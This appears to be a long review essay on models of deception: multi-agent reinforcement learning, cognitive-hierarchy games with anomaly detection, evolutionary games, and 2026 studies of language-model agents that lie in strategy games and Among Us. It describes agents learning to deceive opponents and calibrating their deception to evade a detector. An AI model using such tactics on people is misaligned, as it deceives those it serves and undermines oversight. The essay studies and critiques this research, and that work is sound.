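Red doesn't know what blue believes, so it has to estimate these numbers, which requires second-order theory of mind. A shot to the east looks like a red player's move only if blue knows that the general is there and that red has seen him. If red thinks that blue doesn't know this, it can shoot without losing much of its bonus. The bonus also gives red little reason to fool players who already know its role, since its actions will barely change their minds.

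A separate network, the "deception module", made the estimates. During training it learned from the other players' actual predictions, which a real opponent would not reveal. Aitchison and colleagues discarded the module after training, so the finished red player chooses its moves with an ordinary policy network that receives only what red sees. Donald, by contrast, consults his beliefs about Ivan before every answer. An explicit model of the observer shaped red's policy during training, but the experiment doesn't show whether the policy network learned such a model of its own.

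The bonus did make red harder to identify. At the end of training, blue players gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.617 if they had trained against red players with the bonus, and 0.707 if they had trained against red players without it. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player could average 0.659 from team sizes alone, so they conclude that deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. Four training runs of each kind are too few to support that conclusion, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.617 is plus or minus 0.08, which includes 0.659.

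Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21. Aitchison and colleagues don't report win rates, but the scoring rules put limits on them. Red gets 10 points for killing the general, 5 if time runs out, and −10 if blue rescues him. A score of −8.71 means red avoided defeat in between 6% and 9% of games, and −7.21 means between 14% and 19%. Deception roughly doubled red's chances of avoiding defeat, but red still lost at least four games in five. Blue took longer to learn to win against deceptive opponents but ended up with about the same results.

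Red players without the bonus didn't learn to deceive. Deception may not help red much in this game, or it may help but be hard to discover by trial and error. The green players did become deceptive, without being rewarded for it. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pass for green, which made blue hostile to lumberjacks, so green had to stop looking like lumberjacks.

### Why a shallow reasoner can't model a deeper one

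The blue players could represent the possibility that somebody was red, but the victims in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) can't represent the kind of opponent they face. The paper uses the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP), a standard framework for agents that are uncertain about each other, and ranks agents by how deeply they reason. A level −1 agent has no model of its opponent's mind. A level 0 agent assumes that its opponent is at level −1 and tries to infer what the opponent wants. A level 1 agent assumes that its opponent is at level 0, so it can reason about what the opponent thinks it wants, which corresponds roughly to second-order theory of mind.

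In this hierarchy, an agent can model only agents below it. Suppose Ann is at level 1 and Bob is at level 2. Bob's model of Ann includes how she will interpret each of his moves. To model Bob correctly, Ann would need to model his model of her, including her current reasoning about him. But that reasoning would contain his model of her again, and so on without end. A finite hierarchy avoids this regress by preventing Ann from representing Bob, so she can only interpret what he does as the behaviour of some simpler agent.

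Alon and colleagues define a policy as deceptive if the agent using it reasons more deeply than the victim, and the policy serves that agent at least as well as any other, makes the victim favour a wrong hypothesis about the agent, and leads the victim to act against its own interests. Requiring deeper reasoning seems too narrow, because a car seller can fool a buyer who reasons just as deeply if only the seller has inspected the brakes.

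A repeated ultimatum game shows what a deeper reasoner can do. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way; if it refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver is at level 0 and knows of three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two try to keep as much as they can, with one insisting on at least 0.1 of the unit and the other on at least 0.5.

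The receiver handles these types well. The two greedy types open with offers close to zero, so the receiver refuses until they offer more. Refusing has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver accepts whatever that sender offers.

A level 1 sender can predict all this, and pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer. Say that the receiver initially considers the three types equally likely, and that each greedy type would open with 0.5 only once in 200 games. A random sender picks each of the 11 possible offers equally often, so after an opening offer of 0.5 the receiver's probability that the sender is random is

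$$\frac{1/11}{1/11 + 2/200} \approx 0.90$$

The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender could have made any of these low offers, so the receiver keeps accepting them. The sender ends up with 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected it to get, depending on how much the sender insists on keeping.

The trick works because the receiver believes random senders exist. Without that belief, the sender would have to imitate some other type that the receiver treats better than the sender's own. The sender also knows exactly how the receiver makes decisions, including how random its choices are, and few real deceivers know their targets this well.

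### Noticing that something is wrong

The receiver can't work out what the sender is doing, but it can notice that none of its hypotheses fits the sender's behavior. Alon and colleagues give it two tests for this. For each type of sender it knows, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers and compares them with the real sequence.

One test uses gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress well, so the receiver rules out a type if the real offers compress much better or worse than the offers simulated for that type. The other test compares the receiver's total earnings so far with its simulated earnings. A type that fails either test stays ruled out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it concludes that its opponent is outside its models (the ℵ, or aleph, in the framework's name) and refuses all further offers.

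This retaliation costs the receiver money, but the level 1 sender can simulate the receiver and predict that it will carry out the threat. So the sender has to imitate a random sender more closely, by varying its offers and paying the receiver roughly what a random sender would. In the published examples, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's falls by more than 40%.

Under the tests, the sender remains deceptive but becomes better at pretending to be random, and it triggers the alarm only when further pretence would no longer benefit it. Low earnings set off the alarm more often than repetitive offers do. An earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), attributed the alarm in one of the main examples to repeated offers, but the journal version attributes it to low earnings.

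Whether the receiver gains from the tests depends on the sender. Without them, a deceptive sender leaves the receiver with about 0.1 per round. The best settings double this against the sender that insists on keeping 0.1. The sender that insists on 0.5 can offer less, so under most settings it soon triggers the alarm, and the receiver ends up with less than 0.1. That sender also loses a lot, which might deter it from playing at all.

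The journal version also includes an analysis of false alarms. Against a sender that really is random, the receiver should earn about 0.5 per round. Even with lenient settings it earns only about 0.4, because it sometimes mistakes an honest sender for a fraud and refuses its offers for the rest of the game. The chance of a false alarm stays below one half with the most lenient settings and approaches certainty with strict ones.

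With the tests, the receiver gains at most about 0.1 per round against the less demanding deceiver but loses about 0.1 or more against a genuinely random sender. This suggests that the receiver would do better to tolerate being cheated unless deceivers are at least as common as random senders or the threat keeps deceivers away. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is too aggressive and suggest replacing its yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence. A milder response, such as refusing a single offer as a warning, might also help.

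### When the deceiver is outwitted

Alon and colleagues also tested a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A row player chooses the top or bottom row of a table while a column player chooses left, middle or right. There are two possible tables, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and the numbers are what the column player pays the row player:

$$G_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix}\qquad G_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

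Only the row player may know which table is in use. The column player has to infer it from the row player's moves, because neither player sees any payments until the end. The following table shows what happens when the real table is $G_1$ and the row player knows this.

| Row player | Column player | Typical moves | Row player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level −1 | Level 0 | Top, middle | 0 |
| Level 1 | Level 0 | Bottom at first; left | 4 |
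| Level 1 | Level 2 | Bottom, right | −2 |
| Level 1 with anomaly detection | Level 2 | Top, middle | 0 |

The level −1 row player assumes that its opponent chooses at random. It therefore prefers the top row, which yields 2 on average, compared with 2/3 for the bottom row, and this choice reveals that the table is $G_1$. The level 1 row player starts with the bottom row to suggest that the table is $G_2$. The level 0 column player is deceived and chooses left, which would be its best column in $G_2$ but loses it 4 in $G_1$.

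A level 2 column player expects the bluff and punishes it by choosing right. The row player believes its opponent is at level 0, so it attributes these unexpected choices to chance and keeps bluffing. With anomaly detection, it notices that its opponent isn't behaving like a level 0 player and switches to the row with the better worst-case payoff. In $G_1$ that is the top row, which an honest player would also choose. A bluffer does best to stop when its opponent expects the bluff, and it can discover this without understanding how the opponent anticipated it.

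### How much an extra level is worth

In the games that Alon and colleagues chose, each extra level brings a large advantage. The advantage is less dramatic in negotiation. *The Influence of Lying in a Negotiation Setting* (Brok, 2023) adapts Colored Trails, a board game that researchers use to study bargaining, to test whether lying is beneficial. Two players each have four coloured chips and a secret goal on a board of 25 coloured squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. A player earns 100 points for each step towards its goal, 500 for reaching it, and 50 for each unused chip. The players take turns proposing how to redistribute the chips until one of them accepts or withdraws, and they lose a point for each proposal they make.

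In the standard game, players can mislead but can't lie, because a proposal is a commitment, not a statement. In Brok's example, an agent proposes a swap that wouldn't improve its own score. Its partner assumes that nobody makes pointless proposals and wrongly concludes that the agent is heading for one of two other squares. To make lying possible, Brok let agents send messages naming a square as their goal.

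He compared five types of agent. Those with no theory of mind (order 0) learn which proposals tend to succeed. The first-order and second-order agents each had an honest version and a version that could name a false goal. Each type negotiated with all five types, including its own, giving 10,000 results per type.

| Order of theory of mind | Mean gain, honest | Mean gain, able to name a false goal |
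|---|---|---|
| First | 176 | 177 |
| Second | 191 | 187 |

Order 0 agents gained 149 on average. The differences between orders are statistically significant, but those between honest and dishonest agents of the same order are not. (Brok reserves the word "lying" for second-order agents and says that first-order agents "mislead", but under the definition in the Jason models both kinds lie.)

Lying probably failed because the players need each other's help. An agent that lies about where it is going may receive generous offers of chips it has no use for. Misleading proposals are also risky because the partner might accept them. In two of Brok's negotiations, an agent made a proposal that lowered its own score, apparently expecting a better one in return, and its partner accepted. Suspicion doesn't explain why lying failed, because an agent with theory of mind in this game believes the first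 message it gets unless it has already ruled out the square named. It stops believing its partner only after a contradictory message or a proposal that makes no sense for the stated goal.

The value of each extra level also varies between studies of the same game. In 2017, Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij, whose agents Brok adapted, found that first-order theory of mind helped only a little in Colored Trails, while second-order theory of mind helped a great deal. In Brok's version, the step to first order added 27 points and the step to second order added about 10 to 15. His agents could send messages and met a different mix of partners, and either change might explain the different results. Aitchison and colleagues stopped at second order because an earlier simulation study by De Weerd's group had found little benefit in going deeper.

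Reasoning more deeply can even hurt a player if the opponent is simpler than expected. In the Mod game, two players each choose a number from 1 to 24 at the same time, and a player scores by choosing exactly one more than the other (1 counts as one more than 24). Suppose we let one player announce a number first, and she announces 7. A trusting opponent plays 8, so she should play 9. An opponent who expects her to play 9 plays 10, so she should play 11. If she plays 11 against the trusting opponent, she scores nothing. The same false announcement works against either opponent, but only if she judges correctly how deeply that opponent reasons.

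People seem to adjust how deeply they reason to suit the opponent, which makes this judgement harder. De Weerd and colleagues also had people play Colored Trails against their agents, and found that people used second-order theory of mind when their partner did. In a 2019 study of the Mod game without announcements, Kim Veltman, De Weerd and Verbrugge told participants that they were playing against second-order and third-order agents. Participants responded by reasoning at up to the fourth order, and scored higher as a result.

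## Simulated populations of deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators

A contest between two agents shows who wins once both have settled on a way of playing. It can't show whether deceivers would become common in a society whose members can take up deception, or give it up, after seeing how others fare. Researchers study that question with evolutionary game theory. Each agent in a simulated population carries a fixed strategy, such as "deceive" or "tell the truth", and earns payoffs from its encounters. From time to time it compares its payoff with another agent's and may copy that agent's strategy. Agent $i$, with payoff $P_i$, usually copies agent $j$ with probability

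$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(P_j-P_i)}}$$

where $s$ is the strength of imitation. If $s$ is 10, an agent copies one that earns 0.1 more about 73% of the time. If $s$ is 100, it almost always does. Agents also switch strategies at random now and then, so a strategy that has died out can return.

In most simulations of this kind, deception persists, but agents who give up some of their payoff to check what others say can reduce it under some conditions. Agents who are honest but don't check can increase it. These findings depend heavily on the payoffs the modellers chose, and in one recent study a parameter described as a penalty for deceivers helps them.

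### Pretending to contribute

*The evolution of deception*, which Sarkadi published with four colleagues in 2021, treats shared knowledge as a public good. In a public goods game, each participant can put one unit into a common pool. The game triples the pool and divides it equally among all participants. In a group of five, a contributor gets back only 0.6 of the unit it puts in, so each agent does better by keeping it. But each agent receives 3 units if all five contribute and nothing from the pool if none do.

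*Defectors* openly keep their unit. *Deceivers* also keep theirs but pretend to have contributed, for example by sharing false information. *Loners* stay out of the game and collect 0.3. *Peer-punishers* contribute and pay to punish individual defectors, while *pool-punishers* contribute and pay in advance into a fund for punishing defectors. Neither can punish deceivers. *Interrogators* can punish deceivers but ignore defectors. *Hybrids*, which have a peer version and a pool version, punish both.

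The researchers ran six games with different sets of strategies. Each run began with 100 agents, all defectors, and lasted 100,000 rounds. The table gives average shares over 1,000 runs in which an agent always copied a better strategy. Punishers, interrogators and hybrids count as cooperative because they contribute, and the remaining agents are loners.

| Who enforces the rules | Cooperative agents | Defectors and deceivers |
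|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of punisher, with no deceivers in the game | 99.9% | 0% |
| Both kinds of punisher, with deceivers | 19.5% | 61.8% |
| Interrogators and pool-punishers | 18.7% | 59.4% |
| Interrogators and peer-punishers | 20.3% | 59.9% |
| Pool hybrids | 13.4% | 60.2% |
| Peer hybrids | 77.0% | 15.9% |

The formula for the cost of deceiving explains why cooperation collapses in the second row. It builds on the idea from Interpersonal Deception Theory that lying is mentally demanding. Let $n$ be the number of agents a deceiver has to convince, $d$ the share of the population that openly defects, $k$ the deceiver's communicative skill (from 0 to 1), $n_I$ the number of interrogators and $F$ the fine for deception. The cost is

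$$n\,d\,(1-k) + n_I\,(1-k)\,F$$

The term with $d$ represents cognitive load, which grows with open defection because defection makes everybody more suspicious. The term with $F$ represents leakage, the evidence that may expose a deceiver to an interrogator. The model then multiplies the total by 4/99, the chance that any particular agent is in the same group of five.

In the game without deceivers, peer-punishers take over almost completely and eliminate open defection. That makes $d$ zero, and there are no interrogators, so a deceiver who appears among them loses nothing. It keeps its unit and does better than everyone around it, so the others copy it. Even in the worst case for a deceiver of average skill, with 50 open defectors and 50 agents to convince, its load is $50 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5$, which scales to about 0.51, roughly half of an honest agent's contribution.

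Adding interrogators to pool-punishers reduced deceivers from 29% to 21% of the population, but defectors rose from 32% to 38%. Higher fines reduced deception in every game with interrogation, but increased cooperation only in the two games with hybrids. With pool hybrids, cooperation began to rise only when the fine exceeded 800, compared with a standard fine of 0.8 and a contribution of 1. Peer hybrids presumably succeed because neither defectors nor deceivers would be safe if they switched to the other strategy.

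Their success looks fragile, though. With an imitation strength of 1,000, which the study classes as weak or intermediate, cooperative agents made up only 28% of the population. Under the usual formula, an agent with that setting already has a more than 99.99% chance of copying one that earns just 0.01 more, so it is hard to see why making imitation certain should raise cooperation to 77%. The results also varied a lot between runs. Peer hybrids averaged 74% of the population, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

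The study also found that deception wins even against peer hybrids if deceivers are skilled enough. This is close to an assumption, since both parts of the cost contain the factor $1-k$, which is zero for a perfectly skilled deceiver, who therefore has no cost and never gets caught. The study's real example of decentralised checking is a better reason for optimism. Users of Silk Road, an illegal online market, could look up a seller's past dealings on its forums, and the site rewarded members who exposed bad sellers. These checks helped make it the leading place to buy drugs.

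Sarkadi (2024) returned to public goods games in *Self-Governing Hybrid Societies and Deception* to study how well a mixed society of humans and machines withstands large-scale deceptive attacks when its members have limited ability to adapt. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) report in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* that cooperation in that study recovered robustly only if agents allowed for possible deception when deciding how far to trust strangers. According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people instead presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Another drawback of relying on constant vigilance is that it takes mental effort.

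### An arms race in theory of mind

Investigators might also do better by reasoning more deeply about what deceivers think. Sarkadi explored this in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) with the Evolutionary Deception Game, a population of deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind. Investigators had to be one level above deceivers to dominate them. If most deceivers are at level 1, for instance, level 2 investigators can dominate them, but a deceiver that reaches level 2 escapes. Population size and the strength of imitation also influenced which strategy prevailed.

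Sarkadi describes the result as both a cycle of dominance and an arms race, but the two could have different consequences. In a cycle, levels of reasoning can fall again when there is little deception to investigate, while in an open-ended race they keep rising.

Other evolutionary models give reasons to expect a limit on how sophisticated agents' reasoning becomes. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, found that unsophisticated reasoners can persist even if a bigger brain carries no penalty, partly because very sophisticated agents lack the information needed to exploit simpler ones fully. Cooperation favours even lower levels of sophistication. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) reports a related result in the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let the stakes grow. Strategies with limited reasoning flourished, provided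 that agents sometimes made reasoning mistakes and could be tempted by larger gains later. An optimism bias evolved alongside these strategies.

In Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), extra sophistication does have a cost, but it lets an agent deceive less sophisticated agents about its preferences and intentions in some encounters. Heller and Mohlin proved that, even with this deception, essentially only efficient outcomes, those that leave no joint gains unused, can be stable. Under some additional mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when an agent's gain from departing from it is less than the effective cost of deception. Because these models use different games from Sarkadi's, they don't refute an arms race, but they make it unsafe to assume that one would continue indefinitely.

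### Deceiver's Game X

In *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, Sarkadi and Lewis (2024) modelled how lies, bullshit and deception evolve in agent societies. Song and colleagues build on one of that paper's games, Deceiver's Game X, which has three strategies. Deceivers (D) send whatever information, true or false, will lead others to false beliefs. Truth-tellers (T) are honest and don't check what others tell them. Investigators (I) are also honest but do check, which lowers their payoff.

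The game has four parameters: the cost of deceiving, $\theta$; the benefit of deceiving a truth-teller, $\beta$; the cost of checking, $\gamma$; and an "exposure penalty", $\epsilon$. (The first three letters stood for other things in the 2019 model of Donald and Ivan.) Each entry below is what the agent in that row earns against the agent in that column, in the order D, T, I:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&\beta-\theta&(1-\epsilon)(\gamma-\theta)\\ \theta-\beta&0&\gamma\\ (1-\epsilon)(\theta-\gamma)&-\gamma&0\end{pmatrix}$$

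Every encounter is zero-sum because the payoffs measure how far an agent is ahead of its partner, rather than its own gain or loss. For example, when a truth-teller meets an investigator, both are honest, but the investigator loses $\gamma$ by checking and so ends up $\gamma$ behind.

Song and colleagues set $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.25$. With no exposure penalty, the outcomes depend on how costly it is to deceive:

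| Cost of deceiving | Deceiver against truth-teller | Deceiver against investigator | Truth-teller against investigator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta=0.1$ | +0.40 | +0.15 | +0.25 | Deceivers beat both |
| $\theta=0.4$ | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.25 | Each beats one and loses to another |
| $\theta=0.6$ | −0.10 | −0.35 | +0.25 | Truth-tellers beat both |

At a cost of 0.4, the game works like rock, paper, scissors. Deceivers exploit truth-tellers and spread, and investigators then outcompete the deceivers. Once deceivers are scarce, checking is mostly wasted effort, so truth-tellers replace the investigators and deceivers can return. This cycle occurs whenever $\theta$ lies between $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and Song and colleagues observed it in their simulated populations.

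There is one mix of strategies at which all three earn the same on average. With no exposure penalty, the shares are

$$D=\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\qquad T=\frac{\theta-\gamma}{\beta}\qquad I=\frac{\beta-\theta}{\beta}$$

At $\theta = 0.4$, this gives 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators. Raising $\theta$ from 0.3 to 0.4 triples the share of truth-tellers and halves that of investigators, but leaves the deceivers' share at 50%. The deceivers' share doesn't depend on the cost of deceiving, but halving the cost of checking halves it, because investigators can then do as well as the other types with fewer deceivers to catch. A simulated population doesn't stay at this point, but the point is a useful guide to the centre of its cycle.

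Cycles between strategies often produce unexpected results. *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) studied a prisoner's dilemma that included conditional cooperators, who cooperate only with other cooperators, and deceitful defectors, who pretend to be cooperative. Deceit could fare better when it was costly, and better detection of defectors didn't necessarily help cooperation. *When Less is More* (2025) studied a simpler game in which a sender reports the result of a coin toss. The sender earns a reward for misleading the receiver, and the receiver earns one for getting the result right. If senders always lie, receivers do well to believe the opposite, and senders can then mislead them better by telling the truth.

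Some simulated populations settle into a stable state instead of cycling. Hartvigsen (2026), in *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, placed agents on a grid and gave each a probability of telling the truth about its last move. Mixed populations that told the truth at least 75% of the time moved towards honest cooperation, and those below 70% became populations of lying defectors. Both outcomes were stable because agents in either one scored better on average than agents who were honest about half the time. A population that starts slightly less honest can therefore end up lying and defecting instead of cooperating, whereas in Deceiver's Game X a temporary change in honesty would only move the population to another point in the cycle.

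### A penalty that helps deceivers

Song and colleagues also varied the exposure penalty, $\epsilon$, and found that raising it shifted the population towards deceivers and investigators but didn't end the cycle or establish truth-telling. They conclude that exposure penalties alone can't resolve the conflict among the three strategies.

The payoffs support reading $\epsilon$ as a penalty only when deceiving costs less than checking ($\theta < \gamma$). Against an investigator, a deceiver earns $(1-\epsilon)(\gamma-\theta)$, which is then a gain that shrinks as $\epsilon$ grows. In the cyclic case, $\theta$ is greater than $\gamma$, so the deceiver takes a loss, and a larger $\epsilon$ makes that loss smaller. At $\theta = 0.4$, the loss is 0.15 when $\epsilon$ is 0, 0.09 when it is 0.4, and 0.03 when it is 0.8.

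Recalculating the balanced mix shows what this does to the population, and adding a version in which exposure really does cost the deceiver an extra 0.4 shows what a penalty might do:

| Version at $\theta=0.4$ | Deceiver's payoff against an investigator | Deceivers | Truth-tellers | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon=0$ | −0.15 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| $\epsilon=0.4$ | −0.09 | 57% | 20% | 23% |
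| $\epsilon=0.8$ | −0.03 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| Extra cost of 0.4 for the deceiver | −0.55 | 28% | 61% | 11% |

The first three rows reproduce the shift that Song and colleagues saw, which happened because they were making exposure milder. They are right that a genuine penalty would still leave a cycle, but the cycle would centre on a population of mostly truth-tellers. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that punishing exposed deceivers is futile.

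### Committed truth-tellers and committed investigators

The main experiment in the 2026 study sets the penalty to zero, so this problem doesn't affect it. Song and colleagues tested whether a group of "zealots" could reduce deception in the rest of a population. A zealot never changes its strategy, but other agents can copy it. In some simulations the zealots always told the truth, and in others they always investigated. Song and colleagues describe the zealots as AI agents, but they have no better memory, reasoning or accuracy than the other agents, so they could equally represent humans who never change strategy.

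Song and colleagues simulated populations of 900 agents on three networks, with $\theta = 0.4$. On a square lattice, each agent interacts with four neighbours. In a scale-free network, agents also have about four connections on average, but a few hubs have many more. In a fully connected population, every agent interacts with every other. They placed the zealots at random and ran each setting 20 times. Each run gave every agent about 100,000 chances to change its strategy, and they averaged the results over the last 5,000.

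The table, based on results reported by Song and colleagues, shows the proportion of zealots that had the greatest effect in each network and the resulting share of deceivers or truth-tellers among the other agents. In the scale-free network, the effect peaked at low numbers of zealots.

| Network | Truth-telling zealots | Others who deceive | Investigating zealots | Others who tell the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
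| Square lattice | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

Truth-telling zealots backfired in all three networks by helping deceivers. Song and colleagues explain that the zealots give deceivers a permanent supply of victims who neither fight back nor learn. The payoffs suggest that the zealots help deceivers even more by hurting investigators, who would otherwise keep deceivers under control. Against a truth-teller, a deceiver gains 0.10 and an investigator loses 0.25, so most of the deceiver's 0.35 lead comes from the investigator's wasted checks.

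In scale-free networks, nine zealot investigators, or 1% of the 900 agents, are enough to affect the outcome. An agent's payoff is its total over all encounters, so agents on hubs can earn much more than others, and what happens on a few hubs may influence many imitators. The outcome may therefore depend on where the zealots are placed, which is one reason to be careful with an average of 20 runs.

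Song and colleagues also conclude that more zealots aren't always better, and that anyone deploying such agents should calibrate their number instead of maximising it. Their figures for the fully connected population raise a doubt about this. Suppose that a share $z$ of the population are truth-telling zealots and everyone else deceives or investigates. A deceiver's average lead over an investigator is then

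$$0.35z - 0.15(1-z)$$

This is positive once $z$ passes 30%, after which deception should take over all the remaining agents. With investigating zealots, a truth-teller's lead over a deceiver is $0.40z - 0.10(1-z)$, which is positive once $z$ passes 20%. The reported peaks lie exactly at these thresholds. If all the other agents switch at those points, they make up 70% and 80% of the whole population, which match the reported shares.

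So the percentages appear to be shares of all 900 agents, although Song and colleagues describe them as shares of the agents who aren't zealots. If so, the effect on the non-zealots was stronger than it looks. On the lattice, about 98% of them became deceivers at the peak with truth-telling zealots, and 93% became truth-tellers at the peak with investigating zealots. The decline beyond the peak would also be largely due to there being fewer non-zealots, at least in the fully connected population. If 40% of agents are investigating zealots and all the others tell the truth, ordinary truth-tellers make up 60% of the population, which is lower than the 80% at the peak even though there are no deceivers.

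In the scale-free network, by contrast, the effect peaks at 1% or 2% zealots, falls, and rises again to a second, weaker peak near 30%. A shrinking number of ordinary agents can't explain a dip followed by a recovery, so adding a few more zealots does seem to weaken their effect in this network.

The contrast between passive honesty and checking is more convincing than the exact percentages, but it depends partly on the generous assumption that investigators in this model never make mistakes. A real fact-checker who sometimes accused honest people would harm truth-tellers too, as Alon and colleagues' receiver did when it stopped dealing with honest senders after a false alarm.

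### Doing well and doing better than others

Song and colleagues report that, in Sarkadi and Lewis's study, deception became evolutionarily stable only when agents wanted to do better than others, not when they cared solely about their own payoffs. The payoffs in Deceiver's Game X show why this difference can matter. Suppose a deceiver spreads a rumour that leaves it with −0.4 and its victim with −0.5. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would have no reason to spread the rumour, but one that wanted to outdo its victim would, because it would finish 0.1 ahead.

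Now suppose that the deceiver still spends 0.4 but takes the 0.5 for itself, at no loss to the victim. Its lead is again 0.1, so the competitive payoff in the matrix is the same, but deception now also benefits an agent that doesn't care about outdoing others. Song and colleagues' network results use these competitive payoffs, so how far the results carry over to ordinary self-interested agents depends on how much of the benefit $\beta$ is the deceiver's gain and how much is the victim's loss.

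The findings from the 2021 public goods games don't depend on rivalry in the same way. Agents in those games earn payoffs for themselves, and deceivers prosper because they lose less by pretending to contribute than by contributing. Deception could even become evolutionarily stable if deceivers were skilled enough. The claim that deception needs rivalry to become stable therefore applies to Sarkadi and Lewis's game and isn't a general law.

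Rivalry also affects whether threats can deter deceivers. In Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game, the receiver's threat to refuse all further offers made the sender moderate its behaviour. Citing the arms race study, Song and colleagues say that such defences work only when agents care about their own payoffs, and that deceivers who will harm themselves to harm others probably can't be deterred. That seems right for deceivers who only want their victims to suffer. But a sender who wants to finish ahead still has a reason to avoid being caught, because both players get nothing in a round when the receiver refuses, so the sender can't extend its lead.

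### What strategy labels leave out

The agents in these simulations have a label and a payoff instead of the belief base, goals and plans of a Jason agent. In *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, Sarkadi (2024) distinguishes models of interaction, which represent what agents say and how this changes other agents' beliefs, from descriptive models, which follow the overall state of a society. A descriptive model doesn't need to represent all the reasoning behind a message, so it is practical to simulate hundreds of agents over many thousands of rounds and see whether their behaviour becomes stable.

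The population models leave out the choice of whether to deceive. The 2018 car dealer uses the same rules to lie about the Renault and tell the truth about the BMW, but a deceiver in Deceiver's Game X deceives everyone it meets until it copies another strategy. Every attempt against a truth-teller succeeds, so a deceiver can't misjudge its target's trust as Donald misjudges Ivan's. The unintended deception in the 2019 model can't occur either, because the population model doesn't record what agents believe. Even in the theory-of-mind arms race, an agent's level is part of its strategy and doesn't by itself specify what the agent thinks about a particular opponent.

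To copy a successful deceiver, an agent has to know what the deceiver is doing. The simulated agents can't see through deception during play, yet immediately afterwards they can adopt the deceiver's strategy as if it were public. This assumption may be reasonable if copying stands for something like trying out tactics that seem to work, or for a designer updating a product after studying a competitor's. The assumption is less reasonable if successful deceivers keep their methods secret, in which case deception would probably spread more slowly than the models predict.

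Population models and interaction models could each supply what the other lacks. In a population model, the modeller chooses the cost of deceiving and the chance of detection, which an interaction model could in principle calculate from what agents know about each other. Sarkadi notes that nobody has explicitly explored how a deceiver and its target change over repeated encounters, including how their trust and their models of each other develop. Simulating a population of agents that remember past deceptions would be one way to study this. Until someone does, the simulations can show which strategies spread under given payoffs, but not which payoffs a society of agents like Donald and Ivan would produce.

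## Experiments with language-model agents, read through the same theories

The agents in the simulations above follow rules that a programmer wrote or strategies that a modeller assigned. In a language-model agent, a program instead sends a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) a prompt that describes the agent's role, situation and options, then carries out the action given in the model's reply. Nobody writes the agent's lies in advance, and the agent has no belief base that a researcher can compare with its statements.

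To count lies, experimenters therefore need something to stand in for the speaker's beliefs. Experiments published in 2026 used the agent's next action, a fact sheet in its prompt, another model's reading of its words, and a tactic chosen before the agent spoke. The choice matters a great deal. About nine-tenths of the deceptive speech was vague in one study but plainly false in another study of the same game.

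### Announcing one attack and making another

The simplest check on an announcement is whether the agent carries it out. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, used this check in a game with 20 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Each turn, an agent can build clean industry, dirty industry or weapons, and can attack a neighbour to seize its industry. Dirty industry and surplus weapons use up a shared biosphere, and everybody loses if it runs out. The experimenters also deceived the agents throughout the game by falsely stating in the prompt that clean industry could restore the biosphere.

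In most runs of the main experiment, agents told their neighbours whom, if anyone, they would attack next turn. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these announcements with what the agents then did. They counted three kinds of lie. A bluff threatens an attack that the agent doesn't carry out, a diversion names one target before the agent attacks another, and a backstab promises peace before an attack. When the prompt said nothing about lying, 44% of announcements were lies by this measure. When it said that lying was allowed, the figure rose to 65%, mostly because diversions doubled from 17% to 34%. Backstabs stayed at 2% or less, but that figure also depends on how often agents promised peace, since an agent can only backstab after making such a promise.

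An agent can break an announcement without having lied in the Jason sense. It may announce an attack honestly, then have good reason to change its plan when it sees that its target has armed itself. The 44% must include some changes of plan, but the study provides no way to tell how many. The rise to 65% is better evidence of lying, because permission to lie gives an agent no obvious new reason to change its mind about whom to attack.

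Bhandary and colleagues also ran the game with rule-based agents, whose building and attacking depend on a few fixed numbers, drawn at random for each run. They then picked out the 1% of runs that came closest to each language-model experiment. These runs matched the overall trend in resources and the rate of attacks, but didn't reproduce the effects of changing the prompt. The rule-based agents have no rule for making announcements, so the comparison provides no evidence about lying. A Jason agent would have been more informative about lying, because researchers can read its intentions at the moment it speaks.

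### Vague impostors and lying impostors

In Among Us, a few impostors have a standing reason to deceive because they must kill the crewmates without getting caught. The crewmates complete tasks and hold meetings to vote out suspects. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games, each with four to eight instances of Meta's Llama 3.2 as the players. They then used Google's Gemini to classify what the players said in meetings, with categories from speech-act theory and Interpersonal Deception Theory.

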